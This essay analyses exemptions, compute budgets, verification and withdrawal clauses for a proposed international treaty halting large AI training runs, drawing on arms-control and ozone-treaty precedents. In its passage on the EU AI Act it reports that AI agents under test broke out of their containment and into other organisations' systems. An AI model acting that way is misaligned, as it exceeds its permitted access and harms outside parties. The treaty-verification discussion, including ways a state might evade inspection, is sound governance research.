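Climate treaties have also been lenient with armed forces. The Pentagon pressed for exemptions during the negotiations on the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Governments agreed to exclude from national totals the emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping, and those from military operations under the UN Charter. The 2015 Paris Agreement dropped the explicit exemption but left reporting of military emissions largely voluntary. Many governments report little or include the figures in other categories.

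Two British research groups, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated in 2022 that armed forces and their suppliers produce about 5.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, with a range of 3.3 to 7 per cent. The range is wide because the exemption removed the data needed to measure these emissions more precisely.

### Which limits did the work

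| Exemption | Ceiling | Expiry | Outside approval | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Set each year | Yearly | Required | 16,050 tonnes to 2.85 in 20 years |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine | None | None | None | Around 10,000 tonnes a year |
| Nerve agents and similar | One tonne per state | None | None, but inspections | Small declared stocks |
| Submarine fuel | None | When the material returns to peaceful use | Timing and procedure only | No use yet |
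| Scientific whaling | Set by the state itself | None | Advice only | More than 10,000 whales in the Antarctic |
| Underground nuclear tests | None at first, later 150 kilotons per test | None | None | About 1,180 tests by the two main powers |
| Military emissions | None | None | None | Perhaps 3 to 7 per cent of the world total |

All these things can be counted, so a countable unit is clearly not enough by itself. It matters more whether anyone outside the exempt state sets the limit. Japan, for example, counted its whales carefully but chose its own quota.

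An exemption should also be refused by default unless reviewers approve it. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country received no exemption if the parties did not approve its nomination, whereas whaling went ahead even when the whaling commission's scientists criticised the permit.

A substitute also helped the United States do without nuclear tests after 1992, when its laboratories learned to simulate them on supercomputers, though the end of the Cold War probably mattered more.

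The exemptions that stayed small mostly concerned things that governments did not want very badly, so their drafting deserves only part of the credit. Strawberry growers had less political influence than military leaders, most of whom had lost interest in nerve gas. None of these cases shows a well-written limit holding back a powerful government that badly wanted more, which is the situation a halt would face. The better clauses did make an exemption's growth visible and require a new decision each time, which gave other governments a chance to object.

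### Applying the limits to AI training

FLOP can be counted like tonnes of methyl bromide, but the harm from AI training is not proportional to the total. Ten tonnes of methyl bromide destroy about ten times as much ozone as one tonne, so the parties to the Montreal Protocol could tolerate a large exemption at first and reduce it over time. With AI, a hundred runs slightly above the limit might all be harmless, while a single run using the same total computation might produce a dangerous model. The treaty therefore needs a ceiling for each model as well as a yearly total.

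A fixed ceiling would also loosen every year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, the same ceiling would allow the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years. The parties could make the ceiling fall automatically unless they voted to keep it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention can use a fixed ceiling because defence needs much less of the agent than attack does. A similar gap is hard to find in AI. A ministry that wants to find weaknesses in its power grid before an attacker does needs a model about as good as the attacker's, and probably about as much training. A ceiling high enough for that defence would also allow a capable offensive model.

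An expiry date works well for the permission to train. An approval could name the run, its maximum size and a date by which it must finish, and unused computation would lapse instead of carrying over to the next request. An expiry date is hard to enforce on the model itself, because inspectors can weigh returned submarine fuel but cannot rule out a hidden copy of a model. The ministry might even run the copy unnoticed, since the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s undeclared. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. The treaty could still require the ministry to stop using the model by a certain date, but other governments would largely have to trust it to comply.

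Outside review is easier to copy from the Montreal Protocol, except for its speed. A review cycle of up to three years suits farmers, who know what they will plant. In an emergency, a country may use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide after notifying the treaty's secretariat, and the experts and the parties review the case afterwards. A halt could have a similar rule for post-training. A ministry facing an intrusion might be allowed to exceed the post-training limit slightly after giving notice, at most once a year, while the panel considered anything larger. The methyl bromide rule is safe because the 20-tonne cap limits the damage. A drafter would have to be confident that the extra training could do similarly little harm, so the allowance would have to be small.

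An existing model is the best substitute for a new one. A ministry can also have engineers repair known flaws, disconnect the power grid's control systems from the internet and keep manual controls in working order. These substitutes would be more adequate under a halt than they are today, because attackers could not lawfully train larger models either. The panel could ask each applicant for a plan to manage without an exemption next time, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. But the plan must not consist of research into more efficient training, because that research would give the ministry a stronger model while weakening the halt for everyone.

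### Why purpose is the weakest limit

Governments like purpose tests because they sound principled and don't limit the amount. But one activity can serve several purposes, and outsiders see only the activity. For example, a whale killed for research yields the same meat as one killed for market.

Nuclear explosions are a more serious example. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and described it as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The description had some plausibility, since the United States and the Soviet Union both had programmes to dig canals or release gas with nuclear explosives. In 1976 those two governments agreed to limit each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the same ceiling as for weapons tests, because they knew that a device for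 digging a canal could also serve as a bomb.

AI makes the problem worse because a model's purpose can change after training. To protect a power grid, a model has to read unfamiliar software, find the mistakes in it and work out which ones an intruder could exploit. An attacker needs the same abilities. The ministry could train the model to refuse requests to attack, but it would have the weights, and removing the refusals takes far less computation than training a model. A "defensive" model of that size could also write software and do research for other purposes, including designing its successor.

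"Research" is an even looser category, as a dispute in the European Union shows. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the European Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models after they disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems, and some lawyers argued that the research exemption excludes such testing from the law. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

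Both readings are arguable. The companies can say that they meant to run these tests in isolation, and that an escape is not real-world testing because the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission can reply that agents which broke into real companies' computers were operating in the real world, whatever anyone intended. The Act's drafters apparently did not foresee that laboratory testing could harm outsiders.

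The same exemption would do far more damage in a halt, because a halt regulates training itself and any laboratory can honestly describe its next large model as research.

Purpose can still serve as an additional test within a firm ceiling on size. A panel could follow the ICJ's approach to whaling, which compares a programme's design with its stated aim. It could ask why a model for protecting power grids needs several trillion words of general text, why the planned run is three times the limit rather than one and a half times, and what result would lead the ministry to stop early. Poor answers would justify a refusal, but even good answers should never entitle a ministry to exceed the ceiling, because they would not make the model any less general.

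## Calculating how much exempt training a halt can bear

The assumptions in the MIRI draft are enough to calculate what different fixed ceilings on exempt training would allow. Suppose a defence ministry asks the other parties to exempt a data centre with 10,000 H100s from the treaty. They might instead offer it a yearly budget of 10^24 FLOP of exempt training, or refuse any exemption. If they refused, the ministry could still post-train existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP.

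### From one chip to a year of training

An H100 has a theoretical speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Scher and colleagues assume half that speed, or about 10^15 operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one H100 running all year at that rate performs roughly 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

The exempt data centre performs about 10^19 operations per second. At that rate it reaches the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, and performs about 310 times that amount in a year. The ministry could use all of this to train one model, because the exemption applies to the building and doesn't limit the size of a training run.

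The yearly budget of 10^24 operations is far smaller. One H100 running all year performs 3.1 × 10^22 operations, so the ministry could use up the budget with about 32 of them.

| What the ministry gets | Most it can spend on one model in the first year (FLOP) | Compared with the ban's threshold | Time needed on 10,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt data centre | 3.1 × 10^26 | 310 times | One year |
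| Yearly budget | 10^24 | Equal | 28 hours |
| Post-training only | 10^23 | One tenth | Just under 3 hours |

Assuming that chips run at half their theoretical speed is optimistic, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training at two Chinese companies, mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, which halves an H100's speed. Even at 15 per cent in 16-bit arithmetic, the exempt data centre would reach the threshold of 10^24 FLOP in almost eight days and would still perform about 47 times that amount in a year.

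At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, the 10,000 chips would cost a little over $300 million, so dozens of countries could afford them. A limit on the number of chips would also allow more computing whenever the ministry replaced them with faster ones. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) puts Nvidia's Rubin generation at 3.5 times the 4-bit speed of the GB200 generation before it. An exemption for a facility should therefore limit its computing capacity rather than the number of chips.

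### Comparison with frontier models and government machines

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Nesov, a commentator, puts a 2026 frontier model at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but this is a guess because developers rarely publish these figures. The exempt data centre would need about 19 months to match Grok 4's run and more than four years to match Nesov's estimate.

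Those times make the exemption look safer than it is, because the ministry could use more efficient methods than those of 2025. If training has become three times as efficient each year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, a run of about 10^26 FLOP would now produce a comparable model, and the data centre could finish it in four months. If efficiency has instead grown tenfold a year, the data centre would need about three weeks.

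The halt itself would also help the ministry catch up, because everyone else would have stopped while the ministry kept training. Without a halt, a facility of this size would soon fall behind, since training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

Some existing machines are much larger than this hypothetical data centre. The American supercomputer El Capitan has roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents. If the government used it only for AI training, it could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in a year on the MIRI draft's assumptions, slightly more than Nesov's estimate for a frontier model. Its designers built it for simulations, so its actual training speed would probably be lower.

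The size of China's military clusters is harder to estimate, but a commercial one gives some idea of what the government could take over. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI gives a figure of 700,000 H100-equivalents for an Amazon site. If Colossus 2 has at least that many, Horinger has at least 49,000.

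### What post-training would cover

A ministry with no exemption could still train a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time on about 170 billion tokens, or some 125 billion words. This would take 10^23 FLOP, by the rule of six operations per weight for each token. That is plenty to teach an existing model the ministry's terminology, its document formats and a large archive of intelligence reports. Small specialised models, such as those that pick out vehicles in satellite images, usually take less than 10^22 FLOP to train, so they need no exemption either.

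The limit matters more for skills that a model learns by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce each attempt before learning from it, and this adds about two operations per weight for each token. If one attempt to break into a simulated network takes 100,000 tokens, the same model could make about 1.25 million attempts within the limit. This might well be enough to make it better at defending the ministry's own networks.

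The post-training limit would probably not allow a large jump in general ability. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further. The rounded totals that Scher and colleagues give for the two models differ by about 10^24 FLOP, which suggests that this step took several times the limit. The results of post-training also depend on the model a ministry starts with. The United States and China have strong models, while most other countries would have to use whatever weights companies had already released.

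The draft limits each post-training run but doesn't make clear whether successive runs on the same model add up. Inspectors could refuse to approve a long series of runs above 10^22 FLOP, but smaller runs need no report, and 10,000 H100s could complete a run just under that size every 17 minutes. The treaty should therefore count all of a model's post-training toward the limit.

### What a yearly budget would add

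The draft already allows new models trained with 10^24 FLOP if American and Chinese inspectors approve them. An exempt budget of the same size would let the ministry train in secret and without a rival's veto, but it would be too small for the cyber-defence run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the ministry originally wanted.

The ministry would probably get more out of the budget by post-training a leading existing model, because 10^24 FLOP is ten times the ordinary limit for post-training. A drafter who wants to allow secret training but not larger training should keep the ordinary 10^23 limit in force inside the budget. The parties should also specify how large a run a special permit can allow, because both the MIRI draft and the companion text to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allow such permits for runs above 10^24 FLOP without setting a maximum size.

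The budget also has to say which computation counts. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12 and 23 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If the ministry's spending followed the same pattern and everything counted, it would have perhaps 1 or 2 × 10^23 FLOP left for its final model. If only the final run counted, the ministry could do several times as much training outside the budget as inside it. (These shares measure money. Experiments use chips less efficiently, so the final run's share of the operations is probably higher.)

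The simplest way to enforce the budget is to give the ministry only 32 chips for exempt training. But a run that used the whole budget would then take a year, which is useless in an emergency. With 10,000 chips, the ministry could finish the same run in 28 hours, but inspectors would have to make sure it did no more exempt training for the rest of the year.

### How better algorithms inflate the budget

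Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a fixed budget of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent after three years to 27 times as much compute at the start. The rate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training.

Newer estimates are mostly higher, and they disagree widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a gain of two to six times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and found 16 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared newer models with older ones of equal ability and found that training compute fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year. The median was about ten, but the paper describes this method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of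 AI progress* also estimates about ten, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

| Yearly gain | Value of 10^24 FLOP after one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 50 times | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^29 |

If training became ten times more efficient each year, a compute budget that looks trivial today would be enough in three years to train a model about as capable as a 2026 frontier model.

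Progress would probably be slower during a halt, because all these rates come from an open race and the halt would restrict research into better training methods. Some improvements also help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If future gains follow this pattern, they would raise the value of a small compute budget slowly and benefit an exempt data centre much more.

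Better data is harder to contain. Epoch AI attributes much of the recent progress to it, including data that stronger models generate for weaker ones. This technique is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Small runs can benefit from this as well as large ones.

### Shrinking the budget on schedule

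The parties could divide the budget each year by the expected gain. At a threefold gain, it would fall from 10^24 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. At a tenfold gain, it would fall to 10^22 after two years. Anyone may train at that level without filing a report, so the exemption would add very little unless the treaty's general limits fell too.

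Those limits would have to fall anyway. At a threefold annual gain, the largest undeclared cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects limits on computation to become unworkable if a single consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. A shrinking budget can therefore delay this problem but not solve it if research continues.

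If the schedule assumes a threefold yearly gain and the true gain is tenfold, after three years the budget will allow 37 times as much training power as the parties intended. If they make the opposite mistake, the ministry will have only a thirty-seventh of what they meant to give it. The parties can correct only the second mistake later, so they should start with the faster reduction.

Tests could then improve the schedule. The MIRI draft lets its technical body evaluate models trained within the limits to see whether the limits need to change. Each year, the body could compare the best new model of a given size with the best from the year before. But this method would rely on models the body can see, and a secret exempt programme might be ahead of them.

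### What the arithmetic misses

A FLOP budget does little to limit the discovery of better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would still have been possible if no developer could use more than eight H100s, and the yearly budget is equivalent to 32 H100s. Under the MIRI draft, ordinary runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty should apply the same list to exempt runs. Otherwise the ministry could develop methods that, if they leaked, would make every legal run more powerful.

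Exempt models could also reach civilian developers. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett's 2026 paper, and a ten-gigabit connection can transfer that in under 15 minutes. A developer without the weights could still distil an exempt model by training on its answers. If distillation took the same fraction of the original training compute as it did for DistilBERT, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could reproduce most of the abilities of a model that took 3 × 10^25. DistilBERT was a small model from 2019, so the ratio may not hold for modern ones. The treaty should still ban civilian training on the output of exempt models.

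Allies could pool their budgets by having one state train a model until its budget ran out, then pass the weights to the next. NATO's 32 members would together have 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year. China, which has far fewer formal allies, would have good reason to object. A ceiling on the total compute used to train a model, counted across all states, would prevent this pooling.

Finally, a limit on training does not cover the computation used to run a model. Even at a twentieth of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s could run about 50,000 copies of a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, each producing 100 tokens per second. The ministry could use all of these copies for AI research without using any of its training budget. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that existing models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence this way. A year later,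 Barnett warned that companies were racing to automate AI research, and that models able to do it could drive rapid progress without a large training run.

Inspection is a further reason to prefer a budget for exempt training to an exempt data centre. Barnett suggests that inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as AI research, on chips that run dangerous models, or check that the chips run only approved models. Inspectors could not do either in a data centre that the treaty does not cover.

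## Checking exempt and classified facilities

A limit on military AI training reassures other governments only as far as they can check it. Suppose the parties give a defence ministry a budget of 10^24 FLOP a year and let it keep 10,000 H100s in a classified data centre. The ministry could use up the budget in 28 hours. For the rest of the year, the chips might be idle, running existing models, or training a new one with a hundred times the permitted compute, and the building would look much the same from a satellite. A rival that cannot tell the difference has to plan as if the ministry had no limit.

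### Why states refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control is rare partly because states often refuse the inspections that could dispel fears of cheating. They refuse because inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn things that would help an attacker. An agreement therefore needs inspections that make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without giving the other side such an advantage that it would rather attack or race than keep the agreement. The paper calls the tension between these requirements the transparency–security trade-off.

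Their model shows how much detection the first requirement takes. Leaving out the cost of arming and the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the cheater loses if the agreement collapses, and G is what it gains by succeeding. If G is four times S, inspectors need a one-in-three chance of detection when p is 10 per cent and a three-in-four chance when p is 20 per cent.

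A data centre that can finish a forbidden run in 28 hours makes p very high. The model also assumes that everyone knows at once when a state has armed, but a ministry could keep a finished AI model secret. A halt would therefore need better detection than the formula suggests.

Iraq is the paper's starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. Giving inspectors full access might have proved that Iraq had disarmed, but it would also have shown Saddam's enemies how to reach him.

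The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is more encouraging. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides settled on narrower inspection measures, which included a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. They were able to agree partly because of better engineering and partly because Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military strength.

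### What a classified data centre would give away

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) applied this argument to AI computing. Records of chip use and network traffic could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national security work. Even a series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The other side could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so the ministry would have to guess what future systems could infer from them.

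A facility's location is also sensitive. The MIRI draft requires each party to register the site of every large cluster and allows other parties to attack data centres as a last resort against superintelligence. Its commentary says that gathering chips in declared places makes them easier to disable. A ministry that registered its sites would give rivals a list of targets, although they probably already know where the largest buildings are.

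Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party inspector that reports only whether a state is complying. The MIRI draft's technical body could serve as this inspector, but Article X requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Anything its staff learned inside an American military data centre would go to Beijing. For classified sites, the drafters should instead let the technical body share only its findings on compliance, and the evidence behind them if there is a dispute.

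### How a president can refuse a treaty inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through managed access, in which inspectors enter a site but the host limits what they see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to checking for banned substances. If it keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. It may not refuse a challenge inspection. The convention forbids reservations to its articles, so a state cannot opt out of this duty when it joins.

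Section 307 of the U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* nevertheless lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States on finding that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. This is looser than the GATT's security exception, because the interests need not be essential, the refusal need not be necessary, and the act does not limit refusals to listed circumstances. The president's actions must be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", but the act gives no outsider the power to judge whether a refusal meets that condition.

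Under international law, a state cannot use its own statute to excuse a breach of a treaty, so the United States would still have to allow the inspection. But an official who refused the inspectors entry would be obeying American law. A domestic statute can, in effect, add a self-judging exception to a treaty that has none, without the other parties' consent.

The act adds smaller obstacles. It bars sending samples abroad for analysis. If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, and a rival might have to disclose its intelligence to an American judge to establish probable cause. The president must also report to Congress each year on inspections, including any disrupted abroad, but does not have to report how many the president refused.

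Supporters of the convention objected to the refusal power and the rule on samples. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), they feared that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the convention and that similar laws in other countries would weaken the convention. Nobody knows how much damage the refusal power would do, because no party had requested a challenge inspection by 2025.

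A halt treaty could require each party to submit its implementing law before the treaty takes effect, and could bar a party from exempt training as long as its law allows an official to refuse inspectors. Congress could still change the law later, but the other parties would know about the change in advance.

Managed access would also need adapting. The chemical convention gives the host up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Chemicals often leave traces that survive days of cleaning, but a data centre's operator can erase its records in minutes. Inspectors of a data centre would therefore need instruments that had been recording continuously since before they arrived.

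### An exclusion written into the treaty

The United States took a more open approach with the IAEA. The agency's Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access than the standard agreement, to help them find undeclared nuclear work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that the American version excludes only cases where it would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them.

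In the U.S. Code, Congress broadly bans declaring or inspecting any current or former Defense or Energy department site with national security significance. American officials must accompany inspectors everywhere, and the president must check at least every five years that secrets are not leaking from inspected sites. Before inspectors can take environmental samples, which can reveal hidden nuclear work from specks of dust, the president must find, among other things, that the sampling will not expose sensitive activities.

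The law requires the president to tell Congress which sites the United States will declare and why it removes any from the list, but the president need not name sites that were never on it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the excluded sites are a few buildings or most of the weapons complex.

This secrecy does limited harm to the nuclear treaty because the United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons, and *22 USC 8101* describes its participation in the protocol as completely voluntary. Under a treaty to halt AI training, the same exclusion would cover banned activities. For example, it would probably keep inspectors out of the El Capitan supercomputer.

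### Where the MIRI draft gives a veto

Article VII(5) of the MIRI draft allows different inspection methods for sites sensitive for national security, such as more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues insist someone still has to check these sites, but worry that countries may see lighter treatment as unfair.

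Under the rule, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a site, the site's AI hardware must be switched off, and inspectors or approved instruments must keep confirming that it stays off. But the American and Chinese vetoes apply here too. Either country could block an intrusive method at its own data centre, then block the finding that the remaining methods are too weak.

Undeclared sites are even harder to check. Inspectors have a continuing right to monitor declared clusters, but they can enter a suspected secret one only through a challenge inspection under Article X. Either country can veto that inspection, even at its own sites. The inspected country can also reject individual inspectors, because both sides have to approve them. The 24-hour deadline for access starts only after the council has agreed, so it does not help against a veto.

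The veto works like a self-judging exception but is easier to use. A government that invokes an exception has to claim an emergency or a security interest, while a council member can vote no without giving a reason and still comply with the treaty.

The draft does include some checks that need no consent. Parties may not interfere with each other's satellites or hide forbidden work from them, and whistleblowers can claim asylum. These checks would help most with large sites and are less reliable for a cluster of 1,000 or 2,000 chips inside an army base, where a challenge inspection would be most useful.

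A better rule would give the United States and China a fixed number of inspections of each other's territory every year, with managed access but without a council vote. The MIRI draft's cap of 20 a year for each country would limit harassment. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces until February 2026, worked this way and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A right to inspect does not guarantee access, and Russia refused to resume inspections in August 2022 after a pause during the pandemic. But the refusal was public, and the United States could declare Russia in breach of the treaty, whereas a vote against an inspection in the draft's council would not be a breach.

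### What inspectors could check without reading secrets

Verification should be designed for what Daley calls "filterability", meaning that the compliance signal can be separated from the secrets around it and the host can verify what leaves the site. The INF sensor met this goal for missiles. A data centre would need several instruments, because each would provide only part of the evidence needed.

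| Method | What it shows | What it might reveal | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting and sealing chips | The most the site can compute | Size of the military's computing force | Usable now with physical access |
| Metering power | Whether the chips are busy | Surges in work during a crisis | Usable now, but cannot identify the work |
| Slowing links between chips | Nothing directly, but it hinders large training runs | Network layout | Usable now, weaker against newer training methods |
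| Rerunning samples of work | Whether the log is honest | Code and data, unless the rerun stays on site | Not yet proven between hostile states |
| Controls built into chips | What each chip has done | Possible back doors | Perhaps two to five years |

Counting the chips in a facility gives an upper limit on its computing power. Inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with factory records while covers hid the rest of the equipment. The MIRI draft treats broken chips as working ones until someone certifies their destruction, which stops a ministry from declaring working chips broken and moving them elsewhere.

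Power is easy to measure from outside the computer hall. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, and the chips alone would use roughly 195 megawatt-hours in a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A meter would quickly expose a training run at a site that is supposed to be idle, but it is much less useful at a busy site, because running existing models can take just as much power.

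Limits on the speed of links between chips help to separate training a model from running one. During training, groups of chips work on different examples and must regularly combine their adjustments to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one exchange transfers 200 gigabytes, which takes 64 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP that processed 16 million tokens between exchanges would need about 100,000 exchanges, which alone would take 11 weeks. By contrast, 50,000 copies of the model, each writing 100 tokens a second, would together send out only about 0.16 gigabits of text per second.

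Newer training methods weaken this limit. If the groups combined their work only once every 500 steps, the exchanges would take less than four hours in total. These methods can make the model somewhat worse, but a ministry might accept that. The MIRI draft restricts research on training across scattered chips partly for this reason, though it cannot remove methods already published. Reinforcement learning is also a problem, because the model spends much of the run producing attempts, which looks like ordinary use.

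Inspectors can expose false records by rerunning parts of the logged work. The operator logs all its work and saves regular snapshots. Inspectors pick short segments at random, repeat the computation from the saved starting point and compare the results. Suppose the ministry hid one run of 10^24 FLOP in a year of otherwise honest work on 10,000 H100s. The run would take up about 1/310 of the year's computing. Inspectors would need to check about 710 random segments for a 90 per cent chance of selecting part of it, and about 1,430 for a 99 per cent chance. If each segment were one minute of work on a server with eight chips, rerunning the larger sample on that server would take about a day.

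Inspectors cannot take the segments away from a classified site. A computer that both sides trusted would have to repeat the work inside the building and report only whether the results match. Neither side would easily trust a machine the other had handled. Identical computations can also give slightly different results on different chips, so the comparison needs a tolerance, which a cheater might exploit. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture whether such methods would work across a whole regime against a state.

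Chips could eventually report their own use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a state cheating in secret, and they expect that retrofitting existing chips might take one or two years. In their draft, they also consider a remote switch that the council could use to disable chips. A defence ministry would be reluctant to install a switch that an enemy might learn to operate in wartime.

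Mauricio Baker and colleagues were also cautiously hopeful in a 2025 survey of the field. They described six largely independent layers of verification, including chip features, attached devices and whistleblowers, but noted that many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested. For now, a halt would have to rely mainly on seals, meters, slow links and people on site.

How much certainty is enough is a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number was based on seismology. Negotiators of a halt could similarly disagree over whether to require 90 or 99 per cent certainty.

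### One site from declaration to dispute

The ministry's data centre of 10,000 H100s could follow a procedure like this, which borrows the MIRI draft's deadlines:

1. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, the ministry declares the site's location, chips and network links. It updates the declaration every 90 days.
2. Inspectors from third countries count the chips, seal the racks, slow the links and fit meters. Engineers from both rival powers take apart spare meters, chosen at random, to look for hidden transmitters.
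3. A device on site compares the meters with the work log and sends out one daily message, "match" or "mismatch". The ministry can read each message before it leaves.
4. Before an exempt run, the ministry gives notice and the inspectors restore the fast links. They slow them again when the meters show that the year's budget is spent.
5. Each month, inspectors choose random segments of the log, and the trusted computer reruns them.
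6. After a mismatch or a missing message, the ministry switches the chips off at once. It acknowledges the problem within 36 hours and explains it within five days, and inspectors get managed access within 24 hours.
7. If the explanation fails, the case goes to the standing panel that judges emergency runs. The chips stay off until it rules.

The chips have to be switched off before the explanation is due, because in the five days allowed for it they could use more than four times the yearly computing budget.

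Under this arrangement, a faulty meter could shut down the ministry's intelligence systems during a crisis. Duplicate meters would make that less likely, and the ministry could move urgent work to another monitored site. If the ministry still refused the arrangement, the other parties should refuse the exemption, because they could not check its limits. The fifth step also depends on a trusted computer that does not yet exist. Until it does, the parties could keep the fast links disconnected and allow no exempt runs at classified sites.

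### Signs of evasion

The first sign of evasion would probably be a mismatch between records. The site might draw more power than the logged work requires, or receive more chips than it declares. Meters might fail repeatedly just before large jobs, or the operator might report unusually many broken chips. A new fibre cable to a neighbouring building could mean that the ministry is joining several small clusters, each below the limit of 16 H100s, into a single large cluster.

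Intelligence services should also look for indirect signs of undeclared training, such as experienced AI researchers who stop publishing and move to a town with an army base. Another sign is a ministry's software becoming much more capable without a declared training run, although better prompts or a smuggled foreign model could also explain that.

Most of these signs have innocent explanations, and a secretive ministry will produce many of them without cheating. Inspectors should ask the ministry about a single anomaly, and inspect the site if they find several unrelated ones there. An undeclared second building is the hardest case, because its chips would not appear in any log. Inspectors could find it only by tracing missing chips from the factory or by acting on a tip.

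## Writing the withdrawal clause: lessons from Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

A government that fails to win an exemption, or refuses the inspections that come with one, can still leave if the treaty has a withdrawal clause. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos found such clauses in most of a random sample of 234 treaties (*The Continent of International Law*, 2016). The law professor Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, though states joined such treaties far more often than they left (*Exiting Treaties*, 2005).

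Article X of the NPT is the closest model for the withdrawal clause of a halt treaty. North Korea has used it to withdraw, Iran is threatening to do the same, and the MIRI draft uses its central phrase.

### What Article X requires

Article X(1) gives every party a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". The party must first decide that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must then give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice describing those events.

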